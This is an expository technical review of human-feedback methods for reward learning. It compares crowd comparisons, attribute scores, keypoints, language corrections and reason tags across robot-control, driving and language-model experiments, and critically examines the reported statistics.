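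To test the procedure, experts and crowd workers labelled clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. Some crowd workers saw only the written task description, while others also saw the experts' five worked examples. In a third condition, the researchers also mixed in pairs with known expert answers, discarded labels from work that fell below a set accuracy, and revised the instructions when they noticed common mistakes. Each addition raised agreement with the experts, which reached 98% in the third condition.

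That is far above the 79% with which Lyu's participants agreed with themselves, but the two figures measure different things. The rules for the left turn are:

- A car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, and a car that collides or leaves the road loses to one that doesn't.
- If that doesn't settle it, the car with the higher average speed is better.
- If the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, the annotator may answer "equal".

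Anyone with the recorded positions and speeds could write a program that follows these rules. The 98% therefore shows that people can learn to apply written criteria accurately, but it is weak evidence that they share a preference. The filters also remove labels that differ from the experts' answers, which would raise agreement even if the annotators had good reasons to disagree.

Many of the other instructions are just as specific. Annotators should prefer a door that is open wider, or a nail driven deeper into the plank. In the video games Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, they should prefer the clip that scores more points. Labels for these games nearly match the game's own reward, except that a person may misread the score or favour a promising position.

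Other rules leave room for judgement. On a straight road, a speed difference of more than 3 metres per second takes priority over lane choice, while a difference of less than 0.2 can be a tie. The rules don't cover the case where both cars stay in the right lane and their speeds differ by 1 metre per second. The instructions for the walking robot illustrate "walking abnormally" with only a few examples, such as slipping or moving on one leg, and don't define it. Human labels probably add most here, because a programmer would struggle to define an odd gait that an annotator recognises at once.

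The rules also rank avoiding a collision above speed, so designers do not have to decide how much delay is acceptable to avoid one. Training still sets this trade-off, because the reward model has to express every comparison as a difference between two sums of rewards. If the clips contain few close calls between safety and speed, the labels do little to determine the trade-off.

### Agents trained on 2,000 comparisons per task

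Yuan and colleagues used these labels in the largest human study described here, in which crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each task. The walking-robot clips are four seconds long, so watching every pair once takes at least 2.2 hours if the two clips play side by side. Labelling one task would take about 6.5 hours at the 11.7 seconds per pair that Lyu and colleagues measured.

In one version, the agents learned from stored recordings scored by the hand-written reward. In another, a reward model learned from synthetic labels, which a simulated annotator computed from the hand-written reward. In the third, a reward model with the same design learned from the crowd labels. The hand-written reward scored all the agents, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

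The table shows averages for the simplest reward model and two learning algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL). Both are standard methods for learning from recordings, but they differ in how they avoid overrating actions that the recordings don't contain. In the MuJoCo tasks, robots walk, hop or run. In AntMaze, an ant-like robot finds its way through a maze, and in Adroit, a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or uses a hammer.

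| Tasks | Algorithm | Hand-written reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| MuJoCo | CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| AntMaze | CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
| Adroit | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Adroit | CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 |

With IQL, average scores from crowd labels are within about ten points of those from the hand-written reward on all three groups of tasks, and within about four points of those from synthetic labels. On MuJoCo, labels from non-experts given a page of instructions worked about as well as labels from a program that makes no mistakes. Yuan and colleagues conclude that human feedback can compete with carefully designed rewards.

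With CQL, the average score for crowd labels on MuJoCo falls by 23 points, while the average for the hand-written reward falls by only three. Much of the drop for crowd labels comes from one set of hopping-robot recordings, where IQL scored 87.1 and CQL scored 1.8 using the same 2,000 human answers. A reader who saw only the CQL result might conclude that the annotators had failed.

The Adroit averages for CQL are stranger, because rewards learned from either kind of label beat the hand-written reward used to generate the synthetic labels, so the hand-written reward can't be the upper limit there. On the recordings of an expert opening a door, CQL scored about zero with the hand-written reward and over 100 with either learned reward. Scale may explain this, since the simple reward model keeps its output for each step between −1 and 1, while a hand-written reward may be much larger. Whatever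 the cause, the result is a failure of the learning algorithm, not evidence that comparisons contain more information than the reward.

Results also varied a lot between runs, and Yuan and colleagues trained each agent only three times, with different random seeds. Nearly all of the gap between synthetic and crowd labels on Adroit with IQL comes from one set of recordings, of an expert using a hammer. Agents trained on synthetic labels scored 127.4 there, while those trained on crowd labels scored 91.2, with a standard deviation of 62.3. That mean and spread would fit two runs at about 127 and one at about 19. Without this set of recordings, the averages are 44.2 for synthetic labels and 44.1 for crowd labels. A single bad run out of 27 may therefore be the only reason crowd labels seem worse than synthetic ones here.

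### A car that waits its turn

Driving is the most interesting test because its hand-written reward was hard to design. Each score is the share of trips in which an agent trained with IQL reached the goal.

| Scenario | Hand-written reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn at a junction | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
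| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The crowd labels and the hand-written reward nearly tie overall because the crowd labels do much better at the junction and worse, by smaller margins, in the other two scenarios. Yuan and colleagues show one left turn in which a slow vehicle blocks the way. The car trained on the hand-written reward brakes too late and hits it, while the car trained on crowd labels stops, waits and then completes the turn.

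The annotators' rules help to explain this because they put reaching the finish first, which is also what the researchers measured. The hand-written reward combines reaching the goal with seven other terms, so an agent can score well on it and still fail more trips. The crowd labels may have succeeded partly because the rules stated the goal more clearly, which the designers could also have done in a program. Testing this would require synthetic labels that follow the annotators' rules instead of the hand-written reward.

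### Where people and simulated annotators disagree

People, unlike simulated annotators, often pick the clip with the lower true reward, and this isn't always a mistake. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's total reward shown above it to help with ambiguous pairs. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most still chose the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring clip can look clumsy or indirect.

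Clips like these should make crowd labels look worse than they are. If annotators prefer a less clumsy gait and the hand-written reward counts only speed and energy, an agent that learns their preference correctly scores lower in the test. The written rules in *Uni-RLHF* have the opposite effect, because they steer annotators towards distance, points and other quantities that the rewards also measure. Similar scores for crowd and synthetic labels could therefore come from accurate labels, rules that resemble the reward, or both.

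Human labels can also train better agents than synthetic ones, even when measured by the task's reward. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on five video games with a version of CQL, and the average score was higher with crowd labels in every game. Three of the differences were tiny, such as 18.6 against 18.5 in Pong. But in Breakout the agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with synthetic ones, and in Q*bert about 11,300 and 8,200.

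Yuan and colleagues suggest that the simulated annotator is short-sighted. It only counts the points scored in a two-second game clip, so it can't distinguish a paddle moving into position from one about to miss the ball, but a person who has played the game can. This advantage should shrink with longer clips, because more of a move's consequences would appear in the score.

With a third algorithm, TD3BC, and the simple reward model, the same crowd labels did worse than synthetic ones, averaging 51.9 on MuJoCo against 74.8. A more elaborate reward model, which weights the steps of a segment differently, raised the crowd average to 71.8. The harm from human errors may therefore vary greatly with the combination of reward model and algorithm, so a finding that crowd labels are "as good as" synthetic ones should be reported with the combination used.

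### Choosing which pairs to show

Two random clips often differ in obvious or unimportant ways, and comparing such pairs gives the reward model little information. Query selection instead uses a program to pick the pairs predicted to be most useful. This can reduce the number of labels a project needs, but it may also make each label slower to produce or less reliable.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed between 0 and 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second looks ideal because it splits the range in half, but no one could see the difference.

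Volume removal, a common selection rule at the time, tends to produce such questions. It scores each question by how much probability the answer is expected to remove from the candidate objectives. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates. A clear question, for which each candidate predicts a different answer, eliminates one of them and removes half of the probability. If the two clips are identical, each answer has a 50% chance under both candidates, so the calculation halves the weight of both and also removes half. The rule gives both questions the same score, even though the second leaves the candidates equally likely and the robot learns nothing from it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical clips always gets the highest possible score.

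Volume removal worked in practice only because the search usually missed the pair that scored highest by its own criterion and stopped at a more useful one. Selecting pairs by information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the uncertainty in the person's own answer. A pair that the person would answer at random has zero gain, and the remaining pairs are easier to judge.

In a later user study, reported in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, and learning was significantly faster with information gain. One likely reason is that volume removal led to more wrong answers in the paper's simulations, especially early on. Users in the 2019 experiments, some of which used a physical robot, also reported that information gain produced easier questions. Bıyık puts the overall improvement in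 data efficiency over the earlier methods at a factor of ten. Those tests used objectives with a few weighted features, so a program could track all the plausible candidates, which isn't possible for a neural network because it has far too many parameters.

Projects with neural reward models usually select pairs by disagreement instead. They train several models on the same labels and show people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Yuan and colleagues tried this with budgets of 100 crowd comparisons. They collected 20 labels on random pairs, trained the models, chose the 40 pairs with the most disagreement, and repeated the last two steps. They also tested selection by entropy, which picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to an even split.

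| Task | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium maze | 47.0 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| Hopping robot | 42.8 | 63.3 | 44.5 |

Disagreement gained 17 points on AntMaze and 21 on the hopping robot, but the AntMaze row is doubtful because two of its scores also appear elsewhere in the paper as results for the full set of crowd labels. The score for random pairs (46.95, standard deviation 11.91) matches the result for CQL with the simple reward model, and the entropy score (62.69, standard deviation 7.51) matches the result for IQL. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone may have copied the wrong figures into the table. If so, the 17 points partly reflect a difference between learning algorithms.

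The hopping-robot row has no such duplicates and is more informative anyway, because the two selection rules differ so much. Entropy did hardly better than random choice. A predicted even split can mean either that the reward models haven't yet learned which clip is better or that the clips are equally good. In the second case, the annotator gets the same kind of question as the one about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Disagreement is less likely to pick such pairs, because once the models have all learned that two clips are equally good, their predictions agree.

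It is harder to estimate how much human time is saved by selecting pairs by disagreement. At 6.9 seconds each, 100 comparisons take about 12 minutes, and the full set of 2,000 takes nearly four hours. The hopping robot reached 63.3 with 100 selected labels and 87.1 with the full set. Reaching 63.3 with random pairs would take more than 100 labels, but the trial doesn't show how many more. Selected pairs may also take longer to judge than random ones, as the similar cheetah pairs did for White's participants. If they took twice as long, selection would save time only if it more than halved the number of labels.

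Annotators also have to wait or come back later while the program retrains its reward models between rounds. *Uni-RLHF* can avoid this delay when an agent is still training, because people label clips from a queue in the meantime and the reward model updates after every 50 new labels. A simulated walker learned to do repeated front flips this way from 200 comparisons. However, some clips in the queue come from an older policy and are less relevant by the time someone judges them.

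Bıyık and colleagues account for the annotator's time when selecting questions. Their program subtracts a time penalty from each question's expected information gain, selects the question with the highest result, and stops when every result is negative. Someone has to choose how many bits a minute of the annotator's time is worth. At one bit per minute, a 6.9-second comparison has a penalty of 0.115 bits, and the program stops when no available pair is expected to provide that much. The penalty can vary between questions, so a pair that takes 14 seconds to tell apart would have to provide about twice as much information.

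## Attribute and keypoint labels from people in control tasks

Yuan and colleagues also collected attribute and keypoint labels from crowd workers and trained agents on them, in one trial for each kind of label. Both trials went well, but neither included an agent trained on overall comparisons. Other studies with human participants have tested richer labels against comparisons, mostly by letting people say in words what they liked or wanted changed.

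### Five attributes of a walking robot

In the attribute trial, crowd workers judged 4,000 pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged walker on five attributes: speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and humanness. This gave 20,000 judgements, ten times as many as in the comparison data for a single task.

Some of the definitions mix description with evaluation. Stride is the greatest distance between the robot's feet, but annotators had to mark a robot as weaker on stride if it was falling, shaking or standing unsteadily. Without this exception, a robot that fell with its legs spread wide would have had the longest stride. The same exception applies to humanness, so both labels partly record which robot was unsteady, and the second adds less information than it would if the two were independent. But the exception also gives an agent that is asked for a long stride some reason to stay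 upright.

Leg preference is high when the left leg drags the right one along, low when the right drags the left, and in between for normal walking. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.5 in all three targets they tested. But on this scale, 0.5 means an even gait only if the most extreme clips favoured each leg about equally strongly.

| Goal | Speed | Stride | Leg preference | Torso height | Humanness |
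|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk faster | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Take longer strides | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hold the torso higher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One policy learned all three goals and improved at each during training. Yuan and colleagues then changed the target every 200 steps in a 1,000-step run, setting speed to 0.1, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 in turn. They varied the target for torso height similarly. The robot's measured speed and height followed the changes.

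This shows that every step from human labels to behaviour works. But a simulator can measure speed and torso height directly, so a program could have labelled both, and people are most needed to label humanness.

Yuan and colleagues therefore checked humanness separately. Five people watched three clips of trained agents, with humanness set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, without knowing which was which. All five chose the 1.0 clip as the most human-like, and four chose the 0.1 clip as the least. The fifth must have chosen the 0.6 clip, so the two lower settings were apparently harder to tell apart.

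If five judges guessed at random, they would all pick the most human-like clip only once in 243 attempts, so the judges clearly saw a difference. However, they all watched the same three clips. If the setting had no effect and the clips differed only by chance, the clips would still have a one in six chance of falling in the intended order. More clips per setting would have made the check much stronger, even with the same five judges.

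The judges also ranked only clips of agents trained on attribute labels, so their rankings don't show how humanlike the best gait looked in absolute terms. Adding a clip of an agent trained on overall comparisons to the same blind test would have taken almost no extra work.

### How many goals would justify the labelling?

Whether reusing one set of attribute labels for many goals saves time depends on how long annotators spend watching clips and how long they spend answering.

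Suppose the attribute labels are collected once and each new goal needs 2,000 comparisons, as in the crowd study. If watching a pair takes w seconds and answering a question takes j seconds, the attribute labels take 4,000w + 20,000j seconds in total, and the comparisons take 2,000w + 2,000j seconds per goal.

| Watching a pair | Answering one question | Attribute labels, all goals | Comparisons, per goal | Attribute labels take less time from |
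|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1 s | 10.0 hours | 2.8 hours | the 4th goal |
| 4 s | 3 s | 21.1 hours | 3.9 hours | the 6th goal |

The second row uses seven seconds per comparison, close to the 6.9 seconds that White and colleagues measured. The two methods would take equal time at two goals if answering took no time, and at ten goals if watching took no time. For the three goals in the trial, comparisons would have taken less time in both rows.

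These figures assume that 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 attribute pairs lead to equally good agents, which nobody has tested. Yuan and colleagues didn't try smaller sets of attribute labels, so 4,000 pairs may be far more than the method needs. If 1,000 pairs were enough, attribute labels would take less time from the second goal onward in both rows.

Three separate reward models would also be less flexible than the attribute model, which lets a user set a speed of 0.7 directly. The comparison method would need new labels for this intermediate goal.

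### Keypoints in two mazes

In the keypoint trial, an agent had to navigate a two-dimensional maze to a target and stay there. Crowd workers watched recordings and marked key movements and turns. Their general instructions were probably written for videos of any kind, since they also listed "the appearance of a person" and "camera switches" as possible keypoints, which one would not expect in a maze. Annotators had to decide how sharp a turn had to be before they marked it, because the instructions did not specify this.

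Both agents in the trial used TD3BC, a standard algorithm for learning from recordings. One also received the position of the nearest keypoint, predicted by a network trained on the marks. Yuan and colleagues trained each agent three times.

| Maze | Without keypoints | With keypoints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 59.5 ± 36.3 | 131.7 ± 33.3 | 72.2 |
| Large | 97.1 ± 25.4 | 150.6 ± 60.2 | 53.5 |

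Scores can exceed 100, the expert's level, perhaps because an agent that reaches the target sooner can spend more time there.

The gains are large, but results also vary a lot between runs. If the numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations, as in the paper's other results, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the medium maze and about 0.25 for the large one. Both mazes show a gain, which makes it less likely that chance explains both results. Still, with three runs per agent, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

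Yuan and colleagues describe the reward only as sparse, meaning the agent seldom receives any. It is presumably the task's own reward for being at the target. If so, the trial tested only whether keypoints help an agent that is already rewarded for success.

The choice of algorithm may also have left unusually large room for improvement. In the four medium and large settings of *Uni-RLHF*'s mazes for an ant-like robot, TD3BC scored at most 0.25 even with the task's own reward, while IQL scored between 30 and 74. TD3BC performed much better with the simpler agent in the keypoint trial, but an algorithm that handles rare rewards well might have gained less from the keypoint labels.

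Comparisons can also provide some information about important moments when they are used to train the reward model that gives different weights to a segment's steps. In the ant mazes, this model raised the average score for crowd labels by 13 points with CQL but made almost no difference with IQL. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the keypoint trial because the agent has a different body, but they suggest a useful baseline for future tests of keypoints.

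Another useful control would be a program that marks a turn wherever a recorded path changes direction sharply. If an agent given these marks did as well as one given human marks, the annotators' work would have added little. Giving the network random positions would test whether the location of the marks matters at all.

Yuan and colleagues report how many pairs they collected for their comparison and attribute data sets, but not how many marks or marked clips they collected for the mazes. Readers therefore can't calculate how much the scores improved per hour of annotation.

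### Telling a robot what to change

A person can watch one clip and say "move faster" or "stay farther from the pan" instead of choosing between two clips. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of feedback against pairwise comparisons, using real people and a real robot arm. Like an attribute label, the feedback concerns one property of behaviour, but it also expresses what the user wants, which "A is faster than B" doesn't.

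A program first has to learn what the sentences mean. Hirota and colleagues trained one network to turn a robot's movement into a list of numbers, or vector, and another to do the same for a sentence. If v_A and v_B are the vectors of two movements and u is the vector of a sentence, the model estimates how well the sentence describes the change from A to B as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−u · (v_B − v_A)))

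where the dot stands for multiplying the vectors element by element and adding up the results. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. Training raises P for pairs that the sentence describes correctly, so "move faster" comes to point in the direction in which movements get faster. At this stage the sentences are only descriptions. A pair can carry the label "move faster" even if every user would prefer a slower robot.

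When a user watches a movement with vector v and asks for a change u, the program treats v + u as an imaginary improved movement. The reward model learns to score v + u higher than the movement the user saw. It also learns to score it higher than v + u′ for other sentences u′ the user could have chosen, on the assumption that people mention the most valuable improvement first. In simulations, using both kinds of preference worked better than using either alone.

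Using an imaginary movement avoids the need for real pairs of clips that differ in one attribute and little else, which was a difficulty with Guan and colleagues' small-edits method. But the imaginary movement may be physically impossible, and then the reward model learns to give high reward to something the robot can't do. The assumption about what people mention first can also fail, for example if someone asks for more speed because speed is easy to put into words.

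In the main user study, ten people taught a robot arm to take a spoon from a wall while keeping clear of a pan on a stove. Each person answered 20 questions in words and 20 by comparing pairs, and half the group started with each method. After every five answers, the robot showed the movement it currently ranked highest, and the user rated it from 1 to 5.

| | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
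| Movements watched for 20 answers | 20 | 40 |
| Participants who found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Participants who found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Participants who found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Users rated the robot's movements significantly higher when it learned from language than from comparisons. A language answer also took 11.3% less time on average than a comparison, even though people had to type it. Few other studies compare two kinds of feedback this fairly, with the same people and the same task. The ratings also measure usefulness directly, because they come from the people whose preferences the robot was learning.

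Language feedback took less time than comparisons, but fewer participants found it convenient (six, against eight for comparisons). Picking one of two movements is simple once you have watched both, while typing requires you to think of something to say. Someone planning a long labelling session might care more about convenience than about an 11% difference in time.

A sentence can also carry more information than a choice between two movements. The program had learned about three properties: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan, and its success at picking up the spoon. A user can ask for more or less of one of them, which gives six possible messages, or at most 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for the choice. The realistic limit is slightly lower, because users have no reason to ask the robot to be worse at picking up the spoon.

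Several features of the study favoured language. The same ten people had just finished another study in which they corrected the robot in words for up to ten rounds, so they had practised only that method. The instructions gave "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon" as examples, which match the three properties already in the program. The participants were also familiar with machine learning, rating their own experience at 4.1 out of 5 on average.

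The comparison method also chose its pairs at random. The robot had only 32 possible movements, so identifying the best one takes at most five bits of information, and 20 error-free comparisons can provide up to 20 bits. Better-chosen pairs could therefore have narrowed the gap considerably. Hirota and colleagues tested active selection for language in a third study with ten participants. The ratings were not significantly better than with random selection. They didn't test active selection for comparisons, where Bıyık and colleagues had already found it useful.

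The count of 20 answers leaves out a lot of preparation. The researchers recorded 321 movements for the spoon task and used a language model to expand a short list of phrases into 496 sentences. A program then matched sentences to pairs of movements by measuring speed, distance and success. For a property that no program can measure, such as how gently the arm moves, people would have to describe the pairs themselves. Hirota and colleagues say a real application would need a mixture of program-matched and human descriptions.

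This preparation distorts the comparison less than it did in Guan and colleagues' simulated test, where only the attribute method had a head start. Here, both reward models appear to take the same pre-trained vectors as input, so much of the difference should come from the kind of answer people gave. But the program still misinterprets some sentences. In two simulated tasks, it got the direction of change wrong for about one in six new pairs.

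The simulations also showed that as the number of comparisons grew, the reward model predicted the simulated user's choices better on average, but the movement it ranked highest had a lower true reward. The true reward of that movement matters more to the user because it is the only one the robot carries out.

In the earlier study, where people corrected the robot in words, the robot looked for another recorded movement that differed from the last one in the requested direction, without learning a reward. This worked quickly for some users and slowly for others. The robot didn't keep track of earlier requests, so someone who asked for more speed and then for more distance from the pan could lose the speed again. For the same reason, a simulated version sometimes went back and forth between good movements without reaching the best one.

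### Saying which features mattered

People can also compare two clips as usual and then explain their choice. An early example, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), adds questions about individual features to overall comparisons. Hirota and colleagues point out that this only works if someone has designed features that users can understand.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, and then which one's size and which one's colour they preferred. The answers to the size and colour questions depend on what the person wants, whereas an attribute question such as "Which robot is faster?" has the same answer for everyone.

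Suppose walking segment A has speed 0.9 and height 0.4, and segment B has speed 0.6 and height 0.9. An annotator might say that A has the better speed, B has the better height, and B is better overall. The first two answers show that the annotator prefers more speed and more height, and the third limits how much speed can matter relative to height. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, learning from both attribute questions and overall questions was more efficient than learning from either kind alone.

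The method also uses what people didn't mention. If someone explains a choice by height alone, the program treats the other features as irrelevant. It then creates a new pair by swapping the speeds, so that A has speed 0.6 and B has speed 0.9, and keeps the answer that B is better. If the annotator mentions one of five attributes, swapping different combinations of the other four gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 new pairs for every real one.

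The swap can introduce a bias, however. In the original pair, the preferred segment is slower by 0.3, and in the artificial pair it is faster by 0.3. The simplest explanation for both answers is that speed doesn't matter, but the annotator may have cared about speed and left it out because height was the main reason. Other pairs in which the annotator does mention speed can correct this if there are enough of them.

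Swapping attributes also works better for mushrooms than for robots. A mushroom's size can change while its color stays the same, but a walking robot's speed depends on its stride. Swapping the speeds of two clips while keeping their strides may therefore describe a gait that no robot could produce. The swapped pairs could still help a reward model that takes only attribute strengths as input, but not one that takes joint positions.

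In a user study with the mushroom task, people did not report significantly more effort when they were asked the additional questions. This doesn't prove that the effort was the same, and the result may not carry over to control tasks. People can see a mushroom's size and colour at a glance, but someone who has just judged which robot walks better may have to replay both clips to compare their strides.

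Peng and colleagues assume that an overall preference is a weighted sum of preferences about features. They mention an exception, someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about the bounciness, colour or size of balls in general. Judging that a gait looks human may be similar, since a viewer can recognise a human-looking gait without being able to say which part of the movement makes it look human.

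Reason tags require less of the annotator. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, annotators compared pairs of runs of a simulated off-road vehicle with the same start, goal and obstacles, then ticked one or more reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The data set contained 350 of these comparisons.

The tags influence the reward only indirectly. One part of the network turns each step into an internal summary, and two separate parts use that summary to predict the reward and the tags. Learning to predict "safe clearance" makes the summary more likely to include the distance to obstacles, but the reward part still has to learn from the comparisons how that distance should affect the reward.

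In tests, the vehicle reached its goal in 67.5% of runs with the task's own reward and in 77.5% when the researchers added the learned human reward. The average path was also slightly shorter, at 10.92 compared with 11.02. These figures measure the combined effect of the comparisons and tags. Isolating the tags' contribution requires a driving test with the same comparisons but no tags.

### Pointing at moments and directing attention

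Annotators can also add marks to comparisons, like the good and bad moments that Holk and colleagues extract from written explanations with ChatGPT-4. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' keypoints, these marks help to shape the reward, so they need a different test, and the obvious baseline is a larger number of plain comparisons. Suppose a comparison takes seven seconds and explaining it takes another 14. An annotator could then make 300 plain comparisons in the time needed for 100 explained ones. The explained comparisons would have to be at least three times as useful to justify the extra time, and a test that gave both methods 100 comparisons could easily fail to show whether they were.

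The program can also help the person by pointing out what to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has received some guidance from a person but is still unsure about certain features of the task. The robot selects comparisons that would resolve this uncertainty and explains to the user which features to pay attention to. In simulation, its selection method beat a standard one by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the selection and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the person's reward, and they worked better together than separately.

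This keeps the answer as simple as an ordinary comparison, and it might prevent mistakes like missing a small collision, as one of Lyu's participants did. But it could also change what the answer means, because a user who is told to watch the distance from the pan may choose the movement that stays farther away even if the other one is better overall. The comparison is then close to an attribute judgement. If the robot has overlooked a feature it needs to learn, its explanations may draw the user's attention away from that feature.

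There is less evidence on keypoints used on their own. A single arXiv search for work from 2025 and 2026 on marked key states found no test of keypoints against comparisons with the same human effort, but one query is far too narrow to show that no such test exists. Okudo and Yamada compared human subgoals with random ones, but not with preferences.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run in Yuan and colleagues' mazes. One group of annotators could mark turns for an hour while another compared clips for an hour. A third group could spend half an hour on each kind of label. Since keypoint agents need the task's own reward, the comparison agents should also receive it, added to their learned reward as in the off-road study. The mazes have an objective measure of success, so scoring the agents would require no further human judgement. More than three training runs per agent would help separate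 the effect of the labels from chance.

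## Comparisons, attribute scores and marked steps in language model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, and choosing a token is an action. The whole answer takes the place of a segment, so annotators read answers instead of watching clips.

In an example from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. It replies that water takes longer to boil there because it boils at a lower temperature. The first claim is false and the second is true. An annotator giving comparative feedback reads another answer to the same question and picks the better one. An annotator giving attribute feedback scores named properties, perhaps 1 out of 4 for correctness and 1 out of 4 for verbosity. An annotator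 can also mark the first claim as false.

Attribute feedback on text is usually an absolute score for one answer, whereas the walking-robot labels indicated which of two clips showed more of a property. Some text attributes also imply a goal. Nearly everyone wants a more correct answer, so a correctness score provides information about the objective, but "A is faster than B" does not. Verbosity is more like speed, since some users want long answers and others want short ones.

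A marked error identifies a location, as a keypoint does, but it also indicates that the marked claim should lower the score. A reward model can therefore learn from such marks without comparisons or a reward from the task.

### Scores and comparisons for the same answers

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets began with attribute scores. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* argues that scoring scales better than comparing when each prompt has several answers. The number of pairs rises from six with four answers to 45 with ten, but this overstates the extra work, because an annotator can read each answer once and rank all ten without comparing every pair.

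*HelpSteer2* (2024) kept the five attributes and scored them from 0 to 4. A helpfulness score of 4 means the answer is extremely helpful, and a 2 means it helps partly but misses the overall goal. Helpfulness is really a rating of the whole answer, while the other four are attribute scores.

Other datasets contained comparisons, but for different prompts and answers, so nobody could tell whether scores or comparisons trained better reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected scores and comparisons for the same answers. Three to five annotators read a prompt and two answers, scored each answer on the five attributes, and then said which was better. They could call one answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both, but they could not declare a tie. They also explained their choice in writing.

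The researchers then cleaned the comparisons. They averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which those three differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filters remove disagreement. But the filters also helped the reward model, which did worse when the researchers put the disputed pairs back.

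One kind of reward model learned to predict the scores, and another learned from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model. The best Bradley-Terry version multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. In the earlier example with scores of 3 and 2, the loss is 1.31 if an annotator prefers the lower-scoring item, and 3.94 if the annotator calls that item much better.

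The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better answer the higher score.

| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores for all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then the same scores converted into pairs | 92.9 |
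| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

Helpfulness scores and comparisons gave about equal results, at 93.0 and 92.7. With 2,985 items, each result has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone. How the researchers used the comparisons mattered more, since ignoring how strong each preference was lowered the result by 1.2 points.

Training on the scores first and the comparisons second gave 93.7. Extending the second stage's change to the model's parameters to about 1.5 times its original size raised this to 94.1. Converting the scores into pairs added nothing, so the gain seems to come from information that only the comparisons contain. These gains are small, and the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its RewardBench score, which makes all the results look a little better than they should.

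The other four attributes did not help on this test. To combine the five predicted scores into one, the researchers searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench itself. Although they could have given every attribute except helpfulness a weight of zero, the five-attribute model still scored slightly lower than the one trained on helpfulness alone. The main result is therefore about ratings and comparisons, and provides little evidence that attribute scores help in judging overall quality. Attribute scores may still be worth collecting if users want to filter answers by length or difficulty.

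The study used the same answers and annotators for both kinds of label, but it didn't control for labeling time. People compared the answers after reading and scoring them, and Wang and colleagues don't report how long each part took. Giving both labels must take longer than giving one, and a project could use that extra time to score more answers. Scoring the answers first may also have made the two labels more alike. Differences in helpfulness scores correlated with preferences at 0.90, and someone who has just given one answer a 3 and the other a 2 will probably prefer the first.

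Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale cannot show which of two answers is better when both deserve a 3. Part of this consistency may come from the instructions, which told annotators to choose the shorter answer if the two were otherwise tied.

### From better labels to better language models

Wang and colleagues also trained language models on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. They tested the results on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts. The policy scored higher with the collected comparisons (52.8) than with pairs converted from helpfulness scores (47.7), but both scores were below the 55.7 the model had scored before this training.

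The training algorithm made a much larger difference. With the best reward model, one standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) reached 58.6 and another (REINFORCE) reached 85.0. As in the tests of crowd labels for robots, a poor result may be due more to the algorithm than to the annotators.

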